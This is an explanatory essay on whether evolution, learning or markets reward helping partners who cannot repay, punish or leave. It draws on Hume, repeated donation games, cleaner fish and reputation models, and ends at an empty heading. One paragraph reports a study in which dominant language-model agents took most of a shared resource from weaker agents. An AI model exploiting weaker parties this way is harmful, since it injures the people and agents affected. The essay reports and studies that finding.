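# Does selection ever reward helping agents too weak to reciprocate?

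## What is being asked, and the terms needed

Biologists, economists and game theorists mostly explain helping by its benefits to the helper. An animal, a person or a firm may gain by giving something up to help another if the other can return the favour, punish a refusal or leave for a different partner. This explanation is harder to apply when the other can do little or none of that, as with an infant, an old man with dementia or an animal in a pen. People often look after such partners anyway. The question here is whether evolution, learning or self-interest would ever produce or sustain such care, not whether people ought to provide it.

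The question is older than evolutionary theory. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among humans, rational, but so inferior in strength of body and mind that its members could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" under the laws of humanity, but not justice. The creatures could hold no property against their masters and would have to give up whatever the masters wanted. Only human compassion and kindness would protect them.

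He reasoned that rules of justice exist because they are useful. People who leave one another's goods alone avoid a fight, and all of them do better. Where one side can take what it likes and "no inconvenience ever results", restraint gains that side nothing, so the rules would never take hold. He made a moral claim about what the strong owe and a causal claim about which rules would come to exist. Game theory bears on the causal claim.

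Hume thought it plainly fitted the relation of humans to animals. He was warier about applying it to people, whose weakness the strong can misjudge. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves so far above the native peoples of America that they abandoned justice and even humanity. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, yet women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance.

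### Three ways of being weak

Hume's creatures have goods, which the masters take, and as Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* (1980), they can obey orders and resent their position, but they cannot retaliate. In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) discusses a different weakness, using the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf's definition of the vulnerable as people who cannot, by their own efforts, add anything to what a society gains from cooperating. An infant fits that definition, but Hume's creatures don't, since they have plenty to hand over. Philosophers dispute whether a theory of justice as mutual advantage can accommodate the vulnerable.

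A weak party, then, is an agent that lacks at least one of three powers, and it matters which.

- **It cannot repay.** A stranger helps a tourist onto the right train. The tourist leaves town that evening and will never do anything for the stranger, though he could have walked off, or made a scene if the stranger had cheated him.
- **It cannot punish.** A new waiter has a manager who shouts at him. He does useful work and he can quit, but while he stays he has no way of making the shouting cost the manager anything.
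- **It cannot leave.** A household has one water company. It pays its bills and can complain to the regulator, but there is no second pipe.

The three powers overlap a little, because a waiter who quits in the busy season also harms the manager. Real cases also combine them. A newborn baby has none of the three, unless crying counts as one of them.

Weakness can also be temporary or permanent, and the two cases are easy to confuse. A roofer with a broken leg can't contribute this month but can next spring, while a man with a severe disability from birth may never be able to. Sugden describes a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state, in which workmates took up a collection for anyone too sick to work. If the sickness is temporary, each contributor is in effect buying insurance, because the worker who is sick now will contribute when others fall ill. This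 reasoning doesn't apply to a member who can never contribute.

### What counts as selection

Selection here means any process in which behaviours vary and the ones that do better by some measure become more common. Genetic evolution is the familiar case, but customs can be selected too. Richerson et al. (2003) argue that because people pass culture on to one another and differ in what they learn, culture shares many properties with genetic inheritance, though it also differs in many ways. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) applies evolutionary game theory both to competing species and to the spread of ideas and behaviours among people. Something similar happens within one lifetime when a learner repeats whatever brought a reward. It also happens in a market when firms that lose money close, and in a training process when developers keep some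 versions of an AI system and drop others.

The simplest mathematical model of selection, the replicator equation, has the same form whether success is measured in grandchildren, imitators or sales. If *x* is the share of a population using some strategy, *f* is how well that strategy does and *f̄* is the population's average, then the share grows at the rate *x*(*f* − *f̄*), so a strategy spreads when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse. But whether selection rewards helping the weak can depend on which measure of success is used. A custom of taking in orphans could spread because neighbours admire and copy it, even if it left the people who followed it with fewer children of their own. A claim that selection rewards care for the weak is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what *f* measures.

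The question is about selection, not motives. If a nurse sits up all night with a dying patient because she is kind, her kindness explains what she did but not why kindness is common. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, make the same distinction. They call people's social preferences a proximate explanation of cooperation, and whatever made those preferences evolve the ultimate one. Hume's creatures depend on their masters' kindness, but his passage doesn't explain what would sustain that kindness in masters who lose by it and gain nothing.

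A motive such as kindness may have spread because it benefited people whose neighbours could return favours, and it may still lead people to help those who can't. Care for the weak would then be a by-product, because selection favoured the motive but not this use of it. Selection could therefore explain the nurse's kindness even if she isn't secretly calculating a return and doesn't benefit each time she acts on it.

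### A small game

The standard model of helping is the donation game. Helping costs the helper *c* and gives the recipient a larger benefit, *b*. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* illustrates it with two men who each produce a blood factor that the other lacks. Each man loses less by giving blood than he gains by receiving it. Suppose *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, and Ann and Ben each decide whether to help the other, without knowing the other's choice. Ann's payoffs are as follows, and Ben's mirror them.

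| | Ben helps | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Ann refuses** | 3 | 0 |

Ann is better off by 1 if she refuses, whatever Ben does. The same is true for Ben, so both refuse and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had helped. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual help isn't one, because either agent could go from 2 to 3 by refusing.

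In a repeated game, the same two agents meet again and again. A strategy is a plan for what to do after every possible history of play. The continuation weight δ (delta), a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the next round counts relative to the current one. If each round has a fixed chance of leading to another, δ can be that chance, and the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), or ten when δ = 0.9.

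In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) compares two strategies. One always refuses to help. The other, tit-for-tat, helps in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players help each other in every round and earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ) each, which is 20 when *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and δ = 0.9. A player who always refuses gets *b* = 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing after that. With the same *b* and *c*, playing tit-for-tat against a tit-for-tat player earns more than always refusing if 2/(1 − δ) > 3, which means δ > 1/3. The general condition is δ > *c*/*b*.

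This works because Ben can stop helping. Everyone always refusing is still an equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because a lone tit-for-tat player would lose 1 in the first round and get nothing for it.

Biologists usually want something stronger than an equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, any different strategy does worse while it is rare. Tit-for-tat meets this condition against constant refusal when δ is above 1/3, but not against a strategy that always helps, because an unconditional helper among tit-for-tat players does exactly as well as they do. Unconditional helpers can therefore become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, refusers can spread by exploiting them. The donation game is one kind of prisoner's dilemma. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) shows that with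 enough repetition no strategy is evolutionarily stable, and that for every equilibrium, some sequence of new strategies can lead the population away from it. García and van Veelen expect populations to cycle between cooperation and its collapse.

A group of game theory results called the folk theorem shows that very many patterns of behaviour can be equilibria in long-repeated games, so there are also a great many equilibria to cycle among. *Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* (Lehmann, Powers and van Schaik, 2022) lists the conditions: the players care enough about the future, they know enough about one another's past acts to hold each other to account, and they don't know when the dealings will end. The players don't need foresight, and the paper applies the same logic to microbes and plants.

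If δ is high enough, nearly any pattern of help between Ann and Ben can be an equilibrium, even an unfair one, as long as it leaves each of them with more than the 0 they would get from mutual refusal. Suppose Ann helps in every round and Ben in every second one. Ann then averages 0.5 a round and Ben 2.5, and this can be an equilibrium because if Ann quits, Ben will quit too and she will get 0. If Ben helps in fewer than one round in three, Ann averages less than 0 and would do better to stop. If Ben can neither help Ann nor hurt her, and Ann counts only her own payoff, she will help him only if something outside the pair gives her a reason to.

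The folk theorem does not predict which equilibrium a population will reach, as Lehmann and colleagues state explicitly. This is still true when players are unequal. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) had pairs of players contribute to a common pot, and varied how much each player had and how much each contribution was worth. All ten versions of the game had infinitely many equilibria, and in most versions one equilibrium was for nobody to contribute. The researchers had to run an experiment to find out what people would do.

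### Sustained and favoured

Helping the weak is *sustained* if no one gains by stopping once everyone does it. It is *favoured* if it spreads, or if agents choose it, over the available alternatives. A proof that helping is an equilibrium shows that it is sustained. García and Traulsen note that this kind of analysis leaves out how a population would get there, and that evolving cooperation from scratch is usually harder than stabilising it.

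In the donation game, when most of a population always refuses to help, tit-for-tat players mostly meet refusers and lose by it, so they can spread only if they are common enough to meet each other. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) gives a formula for the share of the population they must exceed, called the invasion barrier. With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, the barrier is one eighteenth of the population at δ = 0.9 and half the population at δ = 0.5. Below the barrier, selection works against tit-for-tat, even though tit-for-tat would resist invasion by refusers if everyone already used it.

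In a finite population, a few players can get past the barrier by luck. A single newcomer with no advantage has a 1/*N* chance of taking over a population of *N*, and selection favours a newcomer, in the paper's sense, if its chance is better than that. In a large population where the game has only a small effect on reproduction, this happens only if the barrier is lower than one third, which in the example means δ above 3/5. So when δ is between 1/3 and 3/5, tit-for-tat can be sustained against constant refusal, but selection does not favour its replacing constant refusal.

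Unlike that example, Sugden's group of workmates includes weak members. Suppose a few members can never contribute, but the rule still entitles them to receive help. An able member who skips a collection for one of them loses his own right to be helped until he has paid into a later collection. Sugden argues that this rule is an equilibrium if the group is likely enough to continue and those who can never pay are a small enough part of it. Members who care only about their own interest can therefore sustain care for people who are permanently weak.

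He doesn't think self-interest would have created the rule. If mutual aid grows out of tacit, mutually beneficial agreements between pairs, nobody would make one with a person who can never help. He suggests instead that people stretch "everyone who is not sick should contribute" into "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can", or that they find it inhumane to shut anyone out. Both explanations seem plausible, and either would explain how the care began, but neither shows that including the weak does better than excluding them. On payoff alone, the able members do worse under the inclusive rule because they contribute to more collections and get nothing extra back.

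A strategy is "favoured" only relative to its rivals, so the choice of rivals can settle the result in advance. García and Traulsen show that, in the repeated game, more cooperation evolves in a model containing only tit-for-tat, constant help and constant refusal than in one that includes every strategy based on the partner's last move. A model of care for the weak can go wrong in the same way if its agents can only help everyone or help no one. That model would omit a third policy open to Sugden's workmates, paying for the roofer with the broken leg but not for the man who has never been able to work.

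## One strong and one weak partner: repayment, retaliation and leaving

Ann and Ben were equals in the donation game, since each could help and each could stop. Now suppose Ann is much stronger. She can still help Ben in every round, giving him a benefit *b* at a cost *c* to herself, but he can return only a small share *r* of *b*. He does so as long as she helps. If she stops, then from the next round on he returns nothing and also does her some harm *h* each round, perhaps by stealing from her or breaking her tools.

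If Ann goes on helping, she earns *rb* − *c* in every round. If she stops, she saves *c* and still collects this round's repayment, but after that she gets −*h* a round. With later rounds weighted by δ, helping comes to (*rb* − *c*)/(1 − δ) in total, and stopping comes to *rb* − δ*h*/(1 − δ). Helping is at least as good when

*c* ≤ δ(*rb* + *h*)

If Ben repays in full and can do no harm, this reduces to the tit-for-tat condition. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and δ = 0.9, *r* must be at least 0.37 if Ben can do no harm, so he must return about 1.1 of the 3 he receives. If he can return nothing, *h* must be at least 1.1. If he can neither repay nor harm Ann, the right-hand side is zero and she loses by helping, however patient she is.

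Repayment protects Ben only if he can withhold it. If Ann can take what she wants, as the masters of Hume's creatures could, she collects *rb* whether or not she helps, so that term drops out of the comparison and leaves *c* ≤ δ*h*. A captive can therefore be very productive and still have no leverage. Ben must also be willing to do the harm. If he would lose more than he could gain by breaking Ann's tools, and she knows this, *h* is effectively zero.

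Leaving works the same way as harm. Suppose Ben's only response to bad treatment is to leave. Let ℓ be Ann's resulting loss per round, not counting the repayments he would have stopped anyway, and after subtracting whatever a replacement brings her. The condition becomes *c* ≤ δ(*rb* + ℓ), with ℓ replacing *h*. Take the waiter whose manager shouts at him. He does his work either way, so *r* is zero. If *c*, the manager's burden from holding his temper, is 1 a day and δ is 0.9, then ℓ must be at least 1.1 a day for the manager to benefit from being civil. If another waiter can start tomorrow morning, ℓ is close to zero and the right to quit does little to improve the manager's behaviour, though it still lets the waiter escape the shouting.

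### The banker's paradox

An agent's leverage tends to shrink just when it needs help. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) start from the old complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money, because the people in the worst trouble are also the worst credit risks. A hunter-gatherer with a fever or a bad wound was in the same position. Anyone who helped her gave up the chance to help someone else, and got nothing back if she died, left the group or never recovered. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that selection would seem to favour deserting people when they most needed help.

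If Ben has only a chance *p* of recovering enough to repay, the expected repayment falls from *rb* to *prb*. Even if he would repay in full, Ann needs *p* to be at least 0.37 with the numbers above. But need can also make someone more worth helping, because the same help benefits them more. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of holding out a branch to someone who is drowning, which takes almost no effort and soon leaves the person as capable as before. Nursing someone through months of a dangerous illness takes a great deal of effort and may fail.

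Their proposed solution is to become hard to replace. Suppose a person has two friends in trouble. One gives him larger benefits that many others could supply, and the other gives him a smaller benefit he can get nowhere else. He may do better to rescue the second friend and abandon the first, because what matters, in this report's terms, is ℓ, the loss after replacement. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that this explains why people want others to value them as individuals and resent rivals with the same talents. They knew of no experiments on these traits when they wrote, and their solution doesn't help someone who has lost the ability that made them irreplaceable.

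Helpers who expect reciprocation may also be quick to abandon partners who fall ill. André (2010), in *The Evolution of Reciprocity*, argues that it makes sense to respond to a partner's past behaviour because circumstances change, and a missed favour is a sign that cooperation no longer benefits the partner. But unless the helper can see the injury, a favour missed because of a broken leg looks the same.

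Selection may not produce help for temporarily helpless partners even when it would benefit the helper overall. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, simulated pairs of foraging robots that sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot could do nothing for its partner. The partner could free it five times faster by coming over and waiting, but lost foraging time by doing so, and would probably need the same favour later. The robots kept the same partner throughout and had a memory of how often it had helped them. Helping stayed very rare in all ten 2,000-generation runs with unrelated partners.

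The researchers then artificially bred reciprocating robots and added an average of one per generation to the evolving populations. Reciprocity persisted and the robots helped each other fairly often, but selection had not built reciprocity from scratch. The closest reciprocator they found differed from a selfish robot at 15 places in its neural network, and the intermediate versions did badly. Some focused so much on their partner that they neglected to eat. Starting with robots that always helped made no difference, because selection removed this behavior before it became conditional. André and Nolfi conclude that reciprocity needs special conditions to evolve.

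### How much inequality cooperation survives

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied partners who can all contribute, but not equally. In their experiment, 436 people recruited online played in pairs for at least 20 rounds. In each round, both players received tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution and split the result evenly between the two players. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token contributed gives both players 0.8 tokens, so the contributor loses 0.2.

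The two-party condition, with no harm and no exit, predicts that the richer player gains by contributing everything only if the cost of doing so is at most δ times what the poorer player's full contribution brings in. The table gives both amounts in tokens, along with what people did.

| Tokens a round, with multipliers | Cost to the richer player | Return from the poorer player | Average share of tokens contributed |
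|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (×1.6) and 50 (×1.6) | 10 | 40 | 72.2% |
| 75 (×1.6) and 25 (×1.6) | 15 | 20 | 49.0% |
| 75 (×1.9) and 25 (×1.3) | 3.75 | 16.25 | 73.5% |
| 75 (×1.3) and 25 (×1.9) | 26.25 | 23.75 | 45.5% |

(In the first row the players are equal, so either can count as the richer.) Inequality did not visibly reduce cooperation in the third row, where the rich player gave up very little by contributing. In the fourth row the cost is larger than the return, so full contribution cannot be an equilibrium at any δ, yet people still contributed almost half their tokens. One reason may be that a rich player can give less than the full amount. In about one round in eight, both players put in exactly 25 tokens, which was everything the poor player had and a third of what the rich player had. Giving 25 costs the rich player only 8.75, well below the return of 23.75. So when a strong partner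 can choose to give less help, the weak partner's limited leverage may reduce the help without ending it.

The second row is harder to explain, since 15 is less than 20 and full contribution is an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.75. With both multipliers at 1.6 and δ close to 1, full contribution remains an equilibrium up to a split of about 80:20. But near that limit it depends on Grim, an unforgiving strategy in which a player stops contributing for good after a single lapse. People make mistakes, and a single mistake ends cooperation between two Grim players. In simulations by Hauser and colleagues, cooperation evolved where a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift, was an equilibrium. A player using it contributes everything if both players gave the same share in the previous round, and otherwise nothing, so two such players can recover from a mistake. Under the same assumptions, win-stay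 lose-shift is an equilibrium only up to a split of about 67:33. The 75:25 pairs were more unequal than that, and their contributions fell from 54.0% in the first five rounds to 43.9% in the last five.

The poor players in those pairs still did well from the arrangement, earning 50.6 tokens a round on an income of 25, while the rich earned 78.8 on an income of 75. The arrangement is fragile because the rich had little to lose if it collapsed. It is also unclear what either player should regard as fair. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) points out that tit-for-tat equalises payoffs when both players have the same costs and benefits, but that equal payoffs and proportional sharing are separate goals when the players' costs and benefits differ.

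Hauser and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, full cooperation becomes impossible once one player holds more than a certain share of the wealth, because the others then have too little to withhold. That share can be very high. Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, looked for the division of wealth that keeps full cooperation possible at the lowest δ. In one three-player example, the best division gave almost everything to one player, who lost almost nothing by contributing, and a δ of 0.005 was enough for full cooperation.

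They also looked for the division that produces the most total wealth, and found that it can leave the least productive player with no income at all. That player has nothing to contribute or withhold, yet receives an equal share of the pot. The rules of the game guarantee this share, and the other players have no way to keep the pot for themselves, so the model can't show whether they would choose to include someone who adds nothing and cannot repay them.

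Language models have played a similar game in which the strong player had more freedom to take for itself. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four AI agents drew on a shared resource, and some versions gave one of them a dominant position. Without a dominant agent, payoffs were almost perfectly equal. In the version where equality fell furthest, it dropped by 20.5% on average, but the models differed widely. Dominant agents running on GPT-4o-mini took 95.5% of what remained in the pool, while those running on o3 took 20.5%. All had the same formal power over the others, so the difference must come from the models. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

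### Cleaner fish

The best-studied natural case of one-sided cheating involves the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, called clients. It prefers to eat the mucus that protects their skin and scales. A client usually jolts when a cleaner cheats by biting off mucus, so divers can estimate cheating by counting jolts. Most clients cannot cheat the cleaner in return. Although the cleaner is much smaller, it is the strong partner here because it can choose whether to serve the client or exploit it.

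A predatory client can eat a cleaner that cheats. Some harmless clients, called choosy clients, range over several cleaners' territories and leave for another cleaner after being bitten. Other harmless clients, called residents, can reach only one cleaner, and they chase it when it cheats. In the field, cleaners cheat predators least. A client's ability to punish or eat the cleaner seems to affect the rate of cheating more than its access to other cleaners does. But predators also differ from harmless clients in other ways, so the field comparison alone cannot show what the cleaners are responding to.

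Experiments can test these powers separately. Bshary and Grutter (2002) replaced clients with plexiglas plates that carried equal amounts of food. One plate behaved like a choosy client, which does not come back if the cleaner ignores it, and the other like a resident, which waits or returns. The cleaners soon learned to visit the choosy plate first, so being able to leave got a client served sooner. In 2005 the same two researchers tested honesty with plates that carried prawn, which cleaners prefer, and fish flakes. If a cleaner ate prawn, the plate either chased it or fled. Both responses taught cleaners to eat more flakes, so retaliation and leaving can each make a cleaner take less of the food it prefers.

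Leaving can deter cheating even if the two fish never meet again. Johnstone and Bshary (2002), in *From parasitism to mutualism*, used a model to show that cooperation can survive one-sided cheating if the victim has enough control over how long the interaction lasts. A cleaner that bites off mucus risks ending the visit and losing the rest of its meal.

*Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* (Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues, 2026) models how a cleaner's cheating should change during a visit. A client arrives with a need *k* for cleaning. At time *t* it gains *k* − *t* from staying, which falls as fewer parasites remain, and loses *x*(*t*), the cleaner's level of cheating. It leaves when the loss equals the gain. The cleaner wants to take as much mucus as possible but doesn't know *k*. The model predicts that it will cheat less as the visit goes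 on, because a client with few parasites left has little reason to tolerate cheating.

A simple version shows how much protection this gives. If all values of *k* from 0 to 1 are equally common, the cleaner does best with *x*(*t*) = (1 − *t*)/2, which falls steadily to zero. A client with *k* = 0.75 then leaves at *t* = 0.5, with less than a quarter of the benefit it would have got from honest cleaning. If the cleaner knew *k*, it could keep its cheating just below *k* − *t* throughout and leave the client with almost nothing. A client with no better option will accept any treatment that is better than leaving, so needier clients will put up with more. This is the banker's paradox from the client's side.

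Pessina and colleagues tested the prediction on two species, the territorial cleaner wrasse and a roving relative that is less likely to meet the same client again. They filmed 33.5 hours of cleaning in the wild and compared the time before a client's first jolt with the time between its first and second. In the laboratory, 12 fish of each species fed from plates that the experimenters might take away after a bite of prawn. Both species became more cooperative over the course of an interaction, as predicted. The field data include only visits with at least two jolts, so they leave out the most cooperative visits and those that ended at the first bite.

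Not all cleaners behave this way. *Lack of strategic service provisioning by Pederson’s cleaner shrimp* covers 1,028 cleanings, including 371 of predators. Clients jolted or flinched in about 40% of the cleanings, but none was aggressive towards a shrimp. The shrimp did not adjust their service strategically. A partner's ability to do harm may have little effect on the other's behaviour if the partner never uses it.

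### Grooming up the hierarchy

In many monkey groups, help tends to go from the weak to the strong, with low-ranking females grooming high-ranking ones more than they are groomed in return. In 1977 the primatologist Robert Seyfarth proposed a model to explain this. He assumed that females groom others partly to gain their support in fights, and that support from a high-ranking female is worth more. All females would therefore like to groom the top ones, but grooming time is limited and higher-ranking females crowd out lower-ranking ones. As a result, females should do much of their grooming with others close to them in rank.

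In a 2001 meta-analysis, Gabriele Schino found that female primates groom up the hierarchy more than down, and groom more with females close to them in rank. In 2007, Schino also found that primates tend to support the individuals that groom them. These correlations fit Seyfarth's model, but they don't prove that the support was given in return for grooming. A low-ranking monkey may also groom a dominant one so that it will leave her alone or let her feed nearby, in which case she grooms it because it can harm her.

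An experiment with vervet monkeys, described in *The interplay between satiation and temptation* (2025), gives more direct evidence that usefulness attracts grooming. Researchers made one group member the only provider of high-quality food, and the others groomed it more than when a second monkey could also provide the food. The provider's value to the group depended on what the others could get elsewhere, just as ℓ depends on what the waiter could get elsewhere. A monkey that can offer neither food nor useful support has nothing comparable to trade.

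### How much leverage is enough

Any one of the three powers can protect a weak party that lacks the other two, and small amounts of each add up. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and δ = 0.9, Ann must stand to lose about 1.1 a round if she stops helping Ben. If Ben can return only a fifth of what he gets, she would lose 0.6 in repayment, and a threat worth a little over 0.5 makes up the rest. The total needed is proportional to *c*. If helping Ben takes only 0.1 from Ann, 0.11 is enough, so a very weak party can still secure help that takes little from the helper.

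Of the three, only retaliation works for an agent with nothing to offer. Leaving helps an agent only if its partner would lose something if it left, and repayment helps only if the agent has something to withhold. A cleaner fish loses nothing when a client without parasites swims away, but it still has reason not to bite that client if the client might bite back.

The condition compares helping only with stopping, but a strong party may have a third choice, which is to remove the weak party's leverage. Suppose Ben can't repay Ann and she helps him only because he can harm her. Helping him for good lowers her total payoff by *c*/(1 − δ), which is 10 in the example. If she can disarm him or get rid of him for a one-time loss of less than 10, she does better to do that. A strong party can also fence in a partner who might leave, or take by force what a partner would otherwise give as repayment.

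## How reputation treats those who cannot help

Even if Ben can neither repay Ann nor harm her, she has a reason to help him if people who see her turn him away would become less willing to help her. Biologists call it indirect reciprocity when third parties who know a helper's record repay the help. Whether this protects Ben depends on what those third parties think of a man who never helps anyone.

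### Image scoring

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published a simple model of indirect reciprocity in 1998. Strangers meet in pairs and play a donation game, in which only one of them, the donor, can help the other, the recipient. Observers give the donor a good score for helping and a bad one for refusing, a rule known as image scoring. A discriminator is a donor who helps recipients whose score is good or unknown.

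Let *q* be the chance that a donor knows the recipient's score. Where everyone is a discriminator, each of them gives and receives help in every round and earns *b* − *c*. Someone who always refuses soon gets help only from donors who don't know his score, and earns *b*(1 − *q*). Discriminators do better if *q* > *c*/*b*, which is one third when *c* = 1 and *b* = 3. If later rounds count for less, the condition becomes

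*c* ≤ δ*qb*

With δ = 0.9, at least 37% of Ann's future partners must know what she did. This condition resembles the one for Ann and Ben alone, except that her return now comes from people other than the person she helped.

However, a discriminator who refuses to help a recipient with a bad score gets a bad score herself. Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected in 2001 that a self-interested agent would therefore ignore the recipient's score and help only when her own score needed improving. This is a serious problem for a theory of why people shun cheats, but it is good for Ben, because Ann earns as much credit for helping him as for helping anyone else.

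Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, analyse donors who occasionally fail to give the help they intended. If such slips are rare, discriminators and unconditional helpers do equally well when discriminators make up about *c*/(*bq*) of the population, or 42% if *q* = 0.8. At that share, someone who never helps still receives help two times out of three, which is worth 2 a round. Everyone else also earns 2, gaining 3 from being helped and losing 1 by helping. Ben therefore does as well as those who help, but so does anyone who is able to help and never does. Brandt and Sigmund show that these refusers eventually take over, after which nobody helps Ben either.

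Brandt and Sigmund also found that a mixture of discriminators and unconditional helpers can keep refusers out if people know more of their neighbours' scores as they get older and information is good enough on average. The unconditional helpers in that mixture would keep helping an agent that cannot help, although no part of the rule is meant to protect it.

### Good standing and the leading eight

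Sugden had proposed a different rule in 1986, under which everyone starts in good standing. A donor loses that standing by refusing to help a recipient in good standing, but keeps it when refusing a cheat who has lost theirs. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, show that once people make errors, image scoring can't support indirect reciprocity, while good standing can make it evolutionarily stable. They add that good standing requires more information, because observers need to know about intentions as well as actions.

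In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all 4,096 strategies of this kind. Each one specifies when to help, and how to judge a donor given the donor's score, the recipient's score and what the donor did. They identified eight, the "leading eight", that kept cooperation both high and evolutionarily stable. Under all eight, helping a good recipient earns a good score, refusing one earns a bad score, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. According to *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), all eight can be sustained when donors nearly always know the recipient's score and δ > *c*/*b*, the same condition as for tit-for-tat.

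The leading eight norms differ in how they score a good donor who helps a bad recipient. She keeps her good score under four of them and loses it under the other four. But under all eight she should refuse to help, so whether Ben gets help depends largely on whether he counts as good or bad.

### How to class someone who never could help

Most of these models don't consider whether a donor was able to help. In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025), for example, observers judge a donor only by the recipient's reputation and the donor's action. Leimar and Hammerstein had noticed a related gap. In a passage quoted in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* (Bhui, Chudek and Henrich, 2019), they wrote that such models assume fair agreement on "which circumstances define [these] roles" of donor and recipient. Someone who is unable to help, such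 as a man in bed with two broken legs, has refused help only if his neighbours count him as a donor.

Suppose Ben can never help, and the neighbours treat his inability as refusal. He then has a bad score, and Ann's best choice depends on how the neighbours judge people who deal with someone bad. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) compares four rules that differ only when the recipient is bad. The last column below gives Ann's gain from helping Ben rather than refusing him, if her future partners help only people they think well of. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3, δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.8, a good score is worth δ*qb* = 2.16 to her in the next round.

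| Rule | Ann's score if she helps Ben | Ann's score if she refuses | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | −3.16 |
| Simple standing | good | good | −1 |
| Shunning | bad | bad | −1 |
| Scoring | good | bad | +1.16 |

Simple standing allows Ann to refuse Ben, and stern judging requires her to. Both rules are among the leading eight. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006, *Stern-Judging*) simulated natural selection acting on individuals and groups together, and stern judging was the rule that emerged. Only scoring gives Ann a reason to help Ben, but it is also the rule that lets refusers take over.

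The neighbours might instead ignore how Ann treats Ben, perhaps because he takes no part in their exchanges. Refusing to help him then saves her 1 without affecting her score. Like Hume's creatures, he can rely only on her kindness.

Or they might excuse him, since he never refused anyone he could have helped. He then keeps the good standing he started with. Refusing him saves Ann 1 and loses her 2.16, the same as refusing an able neighbour in good standing, so she will help him if she is self-interested.

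If observers excuse people who are unable to help, people who are able can pretend not to be. If observers believe a false plea with probability *f*, an able donor still does better to help as long as *c* ≤ δ*qb*(1 − *f*). With the same numbers, *f* can be as high as 54%, so observers don't have to be especially good at telling shirkers from people who really are unable. If a share *u* of the population really is unable, Ann will more often be in need with nobody able to help her, and the right-hand side is multiplied by a further 1 − *u*.

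Ben cannot help anyone, however harshly his neighbours judge him. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) tests whether a rule is stable by comparing the long-term payoff from keeping a good reputation with the payoff from losing it. That comparison matters for agents who can choose whether to help. Ben has no such choice, so the only incentive argument for treating him badly is that it discourages others from imitating him.

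A community can therefore keep excusing people who are unable to help, but that doesn't mean selection favours it. If one encounter in ten is with someone unable to help, able members of a community that excludes such people each save about 0.1 a round compared with those in a community that excuses them. The excluding community does better on payoff alone, as with Sugden's workmates.

### Phenotypic and involuntary defectors

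In *Evolution of cooperation between individuals*, Lotem, Fishman and Stone (1999) added "phenotypic defectors" to Nowak and Sigmund's model. These are individuals too young, sick or disabled to help, whatever strategy they have inherited. Surprisingly, their presence makes conditional helping more stable.

If every agent is able to help and none makes errors, discriminators among other helpers have nobody to refuse, so they behave just like unconditional helpers. They then have the same weakness as tit-for-tat, since unconditional helpers can drift in and open the way to refusers. But if some agents, called phenotypic defectors, can never help, discriminators avoid the loss that unconditional helpers take by helping them. When one recipient in ten is a phenotypic defector, a discriminator saves up to 0.1 a round, minus whatever she loses because refusing damages her own score. This saving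 can keep discriminators common enough to hold off refusers.

The sick and disabled help to stabilise cooperation among the able because discriminators refuse to help them. If discriminators excused and helped them, discriminators and unconditional helpers would again behave alike, and some other difference would have to limit the number of unconditional helpers.

Able agents who always refuse to help can also keep unconditional helpers from spreading. Sasaki and Uchida (2025) call them "evolutionary shields" for this reason in *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*. In their model, conditional helpers also pass on help they have received, and they fine people with bad reputations. Without the fines, and with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the population settles at half conditional helpers and half refusers. If observers classed Ben with the refusers,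 he would be fined for something he couldn't avoid.

A milder condition is involuntary defection, in which an agent is willing to help and usually can, but sometimes fails through a mistake or a shortage of resources. Panchanathan and Boyd found that such failures let refusers invade a mixture of image-scoring discriminators and unconditional helpers. Michael Fishman found in 2003 that the mixture can repel refusers if everyone plays the same fixed number of rounds. Brandt and Sigmund consider this assumption unrealistic, because people enter a population at different times.

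The results for involuntary defectors don't apply to Ben. Someone who had nothing to share after one hunt can restore his score after the next. Ben never gets that chance, so even a rule that forgives quickly may leave him with a bad score for life.

### What people reward in experiments

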